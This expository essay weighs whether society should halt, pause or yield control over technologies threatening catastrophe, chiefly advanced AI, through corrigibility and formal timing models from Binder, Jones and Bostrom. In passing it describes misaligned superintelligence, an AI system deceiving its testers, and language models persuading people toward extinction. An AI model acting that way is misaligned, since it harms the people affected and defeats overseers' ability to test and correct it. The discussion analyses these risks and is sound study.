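# Whether Humanity Should Halt or Yield Control When Its Technology Threatens What It Values

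## The question and the choices open to a society

People have usually discovered the harms of a new technology while using it, and fixed them as they went. Cars came before seat belts, and household refrigerators came decades before chemists learned that their coolants damaged the ozone layer. With a few technologies, a society may fear that carrying on will destroy most of what it values and leave nobody able to repair the damage. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases have raised this fear, and the most discussed case today is advanced artificial intelligence (AI). What such a society should do is as much a question for philosophers and economists as for engineers.

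In its starkest form, the question is whether humanity should voluntarily stop and give way to something less harmful if researchers established with high certainty that humans were going to wreck the universe, or at least everything people now care about in it. Humans might do this, for example, by building a machine that turned all the matter within reach to a single dull purpose.

Taken literally, the question leaves no choice to make, because ruin would come whatever anyone did. There is a choice only if the prediction is conditional, so that ruin follows if people go on as they are but may not if they change course. Even then, "stop" could mean several different things, and a person can sensibly favour one of them and find another monstrous.

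### What would count as ruin

Philosophers call the feared outcome an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been worth. Extinction is the obvious example, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would also qualify. Someone imprisoned for life at twenty loses most of what lay ahead, as does someone who dies at that age.

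A great deal may be at stake. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, said in a 2019 talk that humanity could survive for billions of years. He thinks people have gained the power to destroy themselves and that future, but not yet the wisdom to make sure they don't.

AI comes into the debate mainly through superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence would outperform people in law, engineering and military planning as decisively as a pocket calculator outperforms them at long division. The worry is that it might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers would reject. Firms face a small version of this problem when they pay salespeople by the contract and the salespeople sign customers who cannot pay their bills.

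Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in TIME in March 2023 that humanity would get no second try at building superhuman AI, because a failed first attempt would kill everyone who might have learned from it. He wrote that regulators would close the whole field if they held AI to the standards of a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the damage would come all at once. A society can wait for the first losses, learn from them, and then stop if a technology does its harm in stages. But if the first loss is total, the society has to decide beforehand, based on argument and indirect evidence, and there will be no earlier accident to persuade people who find the argument weak.

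### Halting, yielding and ceasing to exist

To halt a technology is to stop developing or using it, temporarily or permanently. A homeowner who smells gas can shut the valve until a fitter finds the leak, or remove the pipes and switch to electricity for good. Shutting the valve temporarily makes sense only if someone is looking for the leak. Similarly, a temporary halt to a technology only postpones the danger unless people use the time to learn or build something useful, for example by completing unfinished safety research.

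A permanent halt removes the danger but also gives up the technology's benefits. That loss could be large enough for the halt to meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Ord's book on existential risk sets out a three-step "grand strategy" for humanity, at the end of which people's descendants might colonise whole galaxies. If that required the forbidden technology, a society that renounced it forever would give up most of the future it was trying to protect. This may be why people who want a very strict halt seldom want a permanent one. Yudkowsky wrote of safety work that could take decades, which implies a halt of about that length, and he has not argued that nobody should ever build such machines.

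A society can also yield, by letting another party decide how it should act or correct what it does. In a halt, the society makes the decision itself. A driver who gives up her car because her eyesight is failing prevents an accident on her own judgement, while a drunken guest who lets his host take the keys accepts correction. For humanity, prevention would mean classing itself as a dangerous form of life and ceasing to grow or develop before it did the harm. Correction would begin once the harm was under way. If a stronger civilisation destroyed a couple of cities to contain that harm, and its reasons were good, humanity would have to choose between retaliating and allowing the correction to stand.

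A society can consistently support prevention and refuse correction. It might agree that it ought to restrain itself but deny that any outsider has the standing to restrain it by force. Conversely, a society might appoint a corrector in advance because it expects to lose its nerve or keep finding excuses not to halt.

AI researchers call a machine's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility". *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, an essay written by a human and the AI model Claude, gives the standard definition, which is the property of an AI system that allows people to correct it, modify it or shut it down. A learner driver is corrigible if she lets the instructor use the second brake pedal. The reference article *Corrigibility* says that such an agent reasons as though it were incomplete and perhaps dangerously flawed, and therefore lets a less flawed system correct it, even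 when the correction seems mistaken to it.

*Why corrigibility matters if it matters at all* takes "corrigible" in its plain sense of "correctable" and applies it to any agent, not only machines, so one can ask whether a whole society is corrigible. The idea is harder to apply to humanity than to an AI system, whose programmers can act as the less flawed party. If humanity is the agent under suspicion, someone has to say who the corrector is and why its judgement is better, and every candidate on Earth is either made up of the same people or built by them.

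In an older use of the word, from around 1980, the technology policy scholar David Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people could undo it easily and quickly once they saw that it was wrong. A decision to paint a wall is corrigible, unlike a decision to knock it down. A government can be corrigible in the newer sense even when its decision is not corrigible in Collingridge's. It may obey at once when a court forbids a dam, but its obedience does little good if the valley is already under water.

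In AI safety, yielding control usually means that the machine yields to people. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that stopping the race to superintelligence was of the utmost importance. He also proposed that, if developers do build such systems, they should make corrigibility the system's only target. The strategy is high-risk, and Harms said that almost no empirical work had followed from it, with no benchmarks and no training runs. Under his plan, the machine defers to people. This is the reverse of a society handing its decisions to a machine, although people describe both as settling who has control.

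The last choice is self-extinction, a society's decision to end its own existence. To justify it, one would have to show that humanity does great harm and also that every smaller change had failed or was bound to fail, which is a much stronger claim. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that drink will kill him is recommending that he give up drink. The stark form of the question can still suggest self-extinction, because if humanity itself is the harmful process, stopping can sound like ceasing to exist.

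Self-extinction would not necessarily stop the technology. Shmi, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, has sketched what he regards as one of the likelier ways for AI to bring about human extinction. Over years or decades, people come to feel that life is not worth living and stop having children. Ever better language models help spread the ideas that persuade them, and each person believes they reached the conclusion freely. This is speculation, with no study of persuasion or birth rates behind it, but it is a useful illustration because the machines keep running while the people disappear.

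Yielding control could also lead to extinction. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, an essay published by Edge, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that sincerely wishes people well and is not misaligned in any crude way. It finds that the lives of biological creatures almost never contain as much happiness as suffering, and that suffering has an urgency which happiness lacks. People dimly recognise this urgency when they feel that helping a person in pain matters more than pleasing a contented one. The superintelligence concludes that nobody else should be born. A society that had already agreed to follow its advice would have committed itself to extinction without voting on it.

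### Whose losses count

How bad any of these outcomes would be depends on whose interests one includes. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, while the impersonal view also counts the value of possible future lives. If a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, the child has lost nothing on the person-affecting view, since there is no such child. On the impersonal view, a good life has been forgone, and its value may or may not outweigh the couple's reasons for not having the child.

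The disagreement becomes very large when the two views are applied to a whole species. A last generation might simply not want children and live out its years in comfort, with robots to look after it. Someone who takes the person-affecting view can find little to object to, provided that everyone chose freely and nobody suffered. On the impersonal view, this ending could be among the worst things that ever happened.

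The person-affecting and impersonal views also disagree about delay. If a technology would cure fatal diseases, a thirty-year halt would mean that some people alive today die who could have been saved, which is a strong objection to it on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, thirty years is a small part of a future that might last for billions. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers an argument for a "grand strategy of haste", based on the fact that entire galaxies pass out of humanity's reach every year as the universe expands. He answers that the share lost each year is small. His answer will persuade only readers who already care about the very distant future, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books found his case for caring about it incomplete.

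### Humanity as a single agent

All of this treats humanity as one person, with beliefs, aims and a will. Ord explicitly adopted "the perspective of humanity" in his talk, and his remark about power outrunning wisdom describes the species much as one might describe a reckless teenager. Treating humanity this way lets people ask what would be wise for everyone together, which tends to be overlooked when each government asks only what would be wise for itself.

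No existing body could carry out humanity's answer to this question. Governments decide some things, firms and armies decide others, and much happens that nobody decided. If conclusive proof of the danger arrived, its effect would depend heavily on whether it convinced everyone or only some people. If it convinced most people but left one capable laboratory in doubt, the work could go on. If it convinced only a few powerful people who believed that humanity was a menace, they might impose a catastrophe on everyone else in the name of preventing one.

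Gains and dangers also fall on different people. Suppose that a company with a million owners develops a technology that might kill all eight billion people alive. The owners would take most of the profit but account for only one in 8,000 of the possible deaths. They would be risking their own lives too, but a gamble that seems fair to them may seem very poor to a farmer who owns no shares and was never asked. Future generations also bear some of the risk, and they cannot bargain at all. When someone says that "humanity" accepts a risk in return for a benefit, it therefore matters which people have accepted it.

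### How certain the ruin is, and whether a halt can end

Certain ruin, likely ruin and a small chance of ruin call for different answers, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows. A future in which the technology arrives and goes well scores 100, a future without the technology scores 60, and ruin scores 0. A thirty-year halt reduces the value of the future by one per cent and halves the chance of ruin, and society then goes ahead with the technology. Multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding the results gives the following scores.

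| Chance of ruin if society carries on | Carry on | Halt for thirty years, then go ahead | Halt for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (100%) | 0 | 49.5 | 60 |
| Likely (70%) | 30 | 64.4 | 60 |
| Small (1%) | 99 | 98.5 | 60 |

The best choice differs in each row. When ruin is certain, it is best to give up the technology permanently, because even after thirty years of work the chance of ruin is still one in two. When ruin is likely but not certain, the temporary halt is best. When the chance of ruin is one in a hundred, the loss from delay is slightly greater than the gain in safety.

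Being able to end or extend a halt changes these results. A society facing certain ruin need not commit in advance to going ahead after thirty years. It can halt, reassess the risk then, and extend the halt if the odds are still only even. Its score would be about 59, so it loses almost nothing by keeping the question open. But a society that halts over a one per cent risk and then finds it can never lift the ban scores 60 when it could have scored 99.

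The score for life without the technology matters as much as the probability of ruin. If that life scores 60, a permanent halt is better than carrying on only if the chance of ruin is above 40 per cent. Someone who thinks people could live nearly as well without the technology, and scores that future at 95, should prefer a permanent halt once the chance of ruin passes 5 per cent. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about what to do, because one of them thinks the existing human condition is close to good enough.

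People who are averse to gambling with everything, or who think the ruin would spread to other civilisations, will want to stop sooner than these averages suggest. The calculations also depend on a society being able to know its chance of ruin, which is open to serious doubt. And they omit the background hazard, the yearly chance of disaster while the new technology is not in use. Waiting is also a gamble if nuclear war or a pandemic might destroy a society during its thirty-year wait and the new technology would have helped to prevent them.

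## How much risk justifies waiting

While a society halts a dangerous technology, researchers can make it safer, which lowers the risk of adopting it later. But each year of waiting also exposes the society to another year of the other dangers it faces. How long the society should wait depends on how quickly the research reduces the risk and on how much the society stands to gain from eventually adopting the technology.

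### When waiting stops paying

The simplest model of this choice, Binder's from 2021, weighs the background hazard against the risk of building superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it minimalist in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The only goal in the model is to survive the transition, so the quality of life in the meantime doesn't matter. The model assumes that a safe transition permanently ends the background hazard and that a failed one ends humanity.

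Call the background hazard h a year. The chance of surviving a wait of t years is then e^(−ht), which starts at 1 and shrinks steadily. Call the transition risk r(t) for a society that proceeds after t years. The society has to survive both the wait and the transition, so its overall chance of success is the product of the two:

P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

Suppose that safety research cuts the transition risk by a constant proportion s each year. One more year of waiting then lowers the transition risk by about sr. It also costs about h(1 − r), because an extra year of hazard does harm only in the cases where the transition would have gone well. Waiting pays for as long as sr is larger than h(1 − r). The best moment to proceed comes when the two are equal, and rearranging gives the risk worth accepting at that moment:

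r = h / (h + s)

If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and research cuts the remaining transition risk by 10 per cent a year, the tolerable risk is about 1 per cent. A society that starts with a 20 per cent risk should wait about 30 years for the risk to fall to that level.

A single government may face a larger hazard than humanity. If it believes it has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a war that would destroy it, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 9 per cent and a wait of about eight years. The table shows the chance of success for both the government and humanity when the transition risk starts at 20 per cent.

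| Wait before proceeding | Hazard of 0.1% a year (humanity) | Hazard of 1% a year (one government) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 90% | 84% |
| 30 years | 96% | 73% |
| 60 years | 94% | 55% |

The government's best date is a poor one for everybody else. Proceeding after eight years gives humanity a 90 per cent chance, when waiting 30 years would give it 96 per cent, and competition between several such governments could lower the chance further. In the table, humanity also loses less by waiting too long than by proceeding too soon. Waiting 30 years longer than necessary lowers its chance by two percentage points, while proceeding 22 years early lowers it by six.

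Slower research can justify a longer wait, but if it is slow enough, it justifies not waiting at all. If research cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, humanity should wait nearly 80 years, until the risk falls to a tolerable 9 per cent. If research cuts the risk by 0.1 per cent a year, the tolerable risk rises to 50 per cent, and a society facing a 20 per cent risk should proceed at once because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to be worthwhile.

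In the extreme case where research achieves nothing, s is zero and the formula gives a tolerable risk of 100 per cent. This is because the civilisation faces a constant hazard while it waits. At 0.1 per cent a year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. If it can never make the transition safer, delay only reduces the chance that it survives to attempt it, so it should make the attempt now even if the chance of success is 1 per cent.

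Certain ruin reverses this conclusion. If the transition is bound to fail and no research can help, the chance of success is always zero, so no date is better than another in the model. Anyone who values ordinary life in the meantime even slightly should then never proceed. If ruin is certain today but research still cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about 46 years.

A calculation that counts only a successful transition has the odd result that a 99.9 per cent risk favours proceeding but a 100 per cent risk rules it out. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation can expect to last about another 1,000 years without the technology, and most people would not give up those years for a one-in-a-thousand chance of something better.

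The hazard may not be constant either. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls by 2 per cent annually as governments get better at preventing wars and epidemics. The hazards of all future years then total only about 5 per cent, so a society that never adopted the technology would probably last. If life without the technology were nearly as good, a permanent halt would be reasonable whenever the transition risk stayed much above 5 per cent.

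### Delay when future people count

On the impersonal view, delay has a further drawback, because a good future that starts later is a little shorter. Bostrom examined this drawback in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" and showed that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth ten million years. A society that could gain that point by waiting should accept any delay shorter than that, as long as waiting carried no danger of its own.

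But waiting is dangerous. A year's delay uses up a billionth of a billion-year future, while a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year puts a thousandth of that future at risk, a million times as much. Someone who takes the impersonal view should therefore worry far more about not surviving the delay than about the delay itself, so Binder's formula is still a good guide for them even though it ignores lost time. With the figures above, it gives a wait of decades. A wait of a million years would make sense only if the background hazard were almost zero.

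The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether so much is at stake. He argues that efforts to prevent extinction are worth more in a world where extinction is unlikely, as Riley Harris explains in *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*. Suppose humanity faces the same chance of extinction in every century, and people cut the risk for this century alone by one percentage point. If the usual risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last only a few more centuries anyway, and the cut adds about five years to its expected future. If the usual risk is 1 per cent, the same cut adds a century.

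An enormous future is at stake only if the danger is temporary. If a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from every later threat, getting the transition right is worth almost any effort. Someone who expects new dangers every century should think the transition matters much less, and should give more weight to what happens to people in the next hundred years.

### When the gain is wealth

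Economists usually approach the problem by asking how much risk people would accept to be richer. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) sets out a model by the economist Charles Jones, also from 2024, in which people decide beforehand how long to run AI. While it is on, the economy grows unusually fast and humanity faces a fixed yearly risk of extinction. Both the growth and the risk stop once people switch it off.

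In a simplified model, the value of stopping at a given time is the chance of surviving until then multiplied by people's welfare at the income they have reached. Early on, another year of growth is worth the extra risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further income growth. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/d times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and d is the yearly risk of extinction.

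The result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk, and that people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. They should stop when they come to value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, and the table shows when that happens.

| Welfare gained from each doubling of income | Best length of run | Final income | Total risk of extinction |
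|---|---|---|---|
| The same as from the last doubling | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as from the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much as from the last | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

People in the first row accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become extremely rich, while those in the second stop after a few years. Both groups face the same technology and the same dangers. They differ only in how much they value a second or third doubling of income, and safety testing can't settle that. Bostrom likewise reports that the best running time in Jones's model is highly sensitive to this assumption.

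Houlden extended the model so that the economy can grow without AI, and a pause or spending on research can make AI safer. In the simple model, people who switch AI off never get any richer. In the extended model, if ordinary growth continues at 2 per cent a year, an economy reaches 1.6 times today's income in about 23 years without the risk from AI. AI then offers the same wealth sooner, which is a much weaker reason to take that risk. Ordinary growth would still take 200 years to reach the richest outcome in the table, too long for anyone now alive to see.

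Growth might also reduce the danger. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could shorten the period in which a society can build doomsday weapons but will not yet pay to guard against them. If he is right, a halt that made everyone poorer could prolong the danger. His argument depends on the money going to safety.

Jones found that people should accept a much greater risk if AI also lowers death rates. Someone with a comfortable house may care little about a second one, but will usually want another ten healthy years. When the gain and the possible loss are both years of life, the declining value of extra money no longer makes people reluctant to take the risk.

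### When the gain is a longer life

Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on this kind of gain. He took the person-affecting view and left the impersonal one for later work. He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He thinks this comparison is better than the one several writers have made to Russian roulette, which a sensible person declines to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is likely to die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom hopes superintelligence would cure disease and reverse ageing.

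His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never doing so. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year, and someone who kept that death rate for good would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

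(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years, a figure that assumes medicine nobody has yet invented. For a gain of only 20 years, Bostrom calculates a limit of 33 per cent. The limit also depends on how many people get the treatment. If one person in ten received the full 1,400 years and the rest lived as they do now, it would be 77 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, it would be about 25 per cent.

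Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would change the answer considerably. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than now die in ten years. So the surgery comparison holds only while no gentler treatment is in prospect, since a heart patient who expects a good new drug next year has an excellent reason to put off the operation.

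Some people would not want to live for 1,400 years. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. Anyone who holds this view should want to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether they would still want to live after 800 years.

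The model also gives ruin a value of zero, the same as immediate death. Some failures might be worse than death, for example if a tyrant used the machines to keep people alive in misery. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit on acceptable risk would drop from 97 to about 49 per cent. But Bostrom notes that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

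### Future people, preferences and consent

The sharpest criticism is that the calculation leaves out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make philosophers care about the distant future, now counts only people alive today. A reader argued in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

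Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, like one faction in a parliament, and that it is worth finding out what each faction would want. This is a fair defence of the research, but it means that the 97 per cent figure reflects only one faction's view and should not settle the question on its own.

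A small addition to the model shows how large the other factions would have to be. Suppose a person values humanity's survival, for its own sake, as much as 40 extra years of her own life. The limit then falls only slightly, from 97 to 94 per cent. If she values it as much as 1,400 extra years, the limit is about 49 per cent, and at 14,000 years it is 9 per cent.

Another reader in the same discussion argued that this concern is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The critic replied that most people do care about "the future of humanity", even if they do so incoherently. Falling birth rates are poor evidence that the concern is weak, because a couple who decide against a third child may not be content for everyone else to stop having children.

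People alive today also care about one another's interests. A grandmother might gain from an early launch herself but prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out, because the grandchildren would want her to live long enough to benefit. Häggström objects that they cancel out only among people already alive, which leaves out his own concern for later generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the gamble in the model. He expects that if people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would reject even 1 per cent and think the question mad.

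Bostrom's arithmetic also treats two very different gambles as equal. In a footnote, he allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies then scores the same as certain death for 97 per cent of people, chosen by lot, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, yet for anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, it is better in one respect, because the survivors could rebuild. One can reply that choosing victims is worse than sharing a risk equally, but that appeals to fairness, which the model leaves out. The model shows that life expectancy would rise, but that is far from enough to make the gamble acceptable.

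Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and Häggström thinks developers should likewise get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, which he admits would amount to a complete ban. Bostrom replied to a reader who raised a similar worry that a patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. He added that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process, so it is useful to know which way to nudge it.

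That reply shows that the analysis has some use without consent, but not that anyone may act on it. People who would refuse the operation have a claim against a surgeon who performs it on them anyway, even if the surgeon's calculations are right. The claim is stronger if the surgeon expects to earn a fortune from the operation.

Häggström also fears that politicians and company heads will treat the paper as advice, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one point of view. The paper states that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". A reader in the online discussion predicted that people would still quote the paper loosely, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

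### How long existing people should wait

Launching now or never is an artificial choice, and Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. In the first of these, people go on dying at today's rate until the launch, while research steadily reduces the risk. The best moment to launch comes when the transition risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of death today, m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, and s is again the speed of research. This is Binder's formula with ordinary death in place of the end of civilisation, and the two are identical if success abolishes death altogether. The great difference lies in the size of the hazard. An average of 40 years left to live implies a yearly hazard of 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the figure used for humanity above. With research cutting the risk by 10 per cent a year, the tolerable risk is about 19 per cent,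 where Binder's model gave 1 per cent.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, for example, the best wait is 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch. But average life expectancy, including theirs, rises from 700 years to about 910, because the launch is much safer.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for many combinations of starting risk and research speed, some of which are shown in the table below. The first figure in each cell is the best waiting time if all years of life are equally valuable. The second is the best waiting time if future years are discounted by 3 per cent a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today.

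| Yearly cut in risk from research | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now / now | Now / never | Now / never | Now / never |
| 1% | Now / now | Now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years | 31 years / 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years | 15.5 / 17.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years | 4.8 / 4.9 years |

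(The paper prints 14.3 years in place of the 31, but its own formula gives about 31.)

Discounting matters most when research is slow. With no research progress, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are so far ahead that they hardly count. The simple model's 97 per cent therefore applies only to people who care as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about next year.

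If life after the launch is twice as good, people should want it sooner, and the wait for a 50 per cent starting risk with 10 per cent yearly progress falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before, people should be more careful and wait 8.4 years, when the launch would still have a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom took his estimate of how fast extra years lose their value from health economics studies, but no one in those studies could have faced a choice between 40 years of life and 1,400.

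The averages don't show the conflict between the old and the young. Under the undiscounted formula, with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch. This treats an early launch as a favour to the poor, but a poor person with decades to live might reasonably prefer a better income now to a gamble with her life.

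### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, research always proceeds at the same pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a finished system to study, since they could test it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore divides the wait into the time before the system exists and a pause between building it and putting it into general use.

In one of his examples, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months after the system is ready, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk is 20 or 50 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 per cent. If the risk is 80 per cent, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

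When people can also choose how fast to build the system, hurrying is often best. If building it would normally take five years and the risk today is 50 per cent, the best plan in Bostrom's model is to have the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years ahead of schedule. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80 per cent, hurrying no longer helps.

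The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumed the rates of that progress to illustrate the idea. If the finished system were harder to study than its predecessors, perhaps because it could deceive its testers, the reason for hurrying would disappear. The risk is also still high at the end of the pause. In the example that starts at 50 per cent, 1.3 years of work lowers it to about 26 per cent, and in the model, launching then is better than waiting longer because people keep dying in the meantime.

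Bostrom's analogy of a ship slowing down near the quay also leaves out competition between developers. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. His own example calls for a pause of 1.3 years, which would need an agreement with competitors, and developing AI quickly before the pause may make them less willing to agree.

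The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate while it lasts. With an 80 per cent starting risk, the best pause shrinks from 6.3 years to 2.6 if the death rate doubles, as it might if people used nearly finished systems to make weapons. It grows to 18 years if medicine has already cut death rates to the level Bostrom hopes superintelligence would bring. Longevity research would therefore greatly reduce what people alive today lose from a long halt, so someone who wants a halt has a reason to support that research.

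A pause might also go on too long. Bostrom compares people deciding when to launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Even if nobody changed their mind in this way, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and so would have a personal interest in waiting for decades. By then, others like them would have taken over.

Fixing a launch date in advance would prevent this, but it would also mean ignoring whatever people learned in the meantime. In his last model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk might be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and occasional tests give rough evidence about it. A test can usually distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but not a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. The best approach is then to follow a rule based on the results, launching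 early after a run of passes and working longer after a run of failures.

Compared with launching on the best fixed date, such a rule lengthens the average wait in one of his examples from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. By his measure, people gain in both cases, but only by a few per cent, partly because he assumed infrequent, crude tests. They gain nothing if a test fails and those in charge cannot or will not stop.

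## Keeping decisions about technology easy to reverse

Knowing when to stop using a technology only helps people who are still able to stop. Stopping usually gets harder with time, because a society builds homes, jobs and habits around a technology while still learning its effects.

### The dilemma of control

Collingridge described this problem in 1980 and called it the dilemma of control. His main example was the car, as the philosopher Marvin Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars worked and how drivers used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would run out. Today the harms are plain, but change is harder because planners have laid out whole cities for people who drive.

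Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this to AI because organisations keep adding AI systems to critical infrastructure and may recognise the harm only after much of it has happened.

Technologies become harder to change largely because they come to depend on one another. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, explains that a public service leaving its cloud provider, the firm whose computers it rents, may have to rewrite programs, move large amounts of data, replace security systems and train staff to use new tools. The government keeps the legal right to leave, but it may be unable to do so without interrupting the service. McEachran warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that an emergency shutdown of AI could likewise disrupt work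 around the world.

Collingridge expected better forecasting to fail. A roulette player knows every place the ball could land and the odds of each, but someone judging the car in 1908 could not have listed the possible outcomes, let alone given them odds.

The record since 1980 is better than this suggests. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), points out that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, so chemists can work out what it will emit. Regulators have usually been slow in such cases, but they have caught up. They have had much more trouble when scientists discovered that a technology was doing harm in a previously unknown way, as refrigerator coolants were by destroying ozone.

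Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a prime example of his dilemma, but Parson uses it to argue against him. Engineers could not fully calculate the risks of a reactor or an airliner, but they added several layers of safeguards and learned from many small failures. Parson considers the result a success, with reservations about nuclear waste and weapons materials. He is less hopeful about AI. He lists it among the technologies that are hard to regulate because a single name covers many different activities, so a rule strict enough for the most dangerous of them may be absurd for the rest.

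### The price of being able to change course

Collingridge did not trust forecasts, so he wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He also put this advice as choosing systems that are easy to control and as keeping future options open, and he thought all three versions were equivalent. For example, a farmer trying a new crop might plant only one field of it, water it from a tap she can turn off, and keep some seed from the old crop.

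Her caution also reduces her income if the crop does well, because one field earns less than ten. The drawbacks of corrigibility depend on how many resources it takes to watch for mistakes, how much damage a mistake does while it lasts, and how long it takes to correct.

Large projects tend to do badly on all of these. Collingridge studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the warning signs he found: long construction times, large units, heavy upfront spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such projects can be cheap to run if the original decision was right, but a mistake can be ruinously expensive to correct.

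Suppose a city can build one large power station for £1 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for £120 million each. The small stations cost £200 million more in total. But if the city discovers a fatal flaw in the design after building the third one, it has wasted £360 million instead of £1 billion. On these figures, the small stations are the better choice if the chance of such a flaw is above about 24 per cent.

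The calculation needs a figure for that chance, and Croy's main criticism is that Collingridge has ruled out having one. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor or how much damage it would do. A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, and one who knows nothing about the likely errors can't say whether to spend 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

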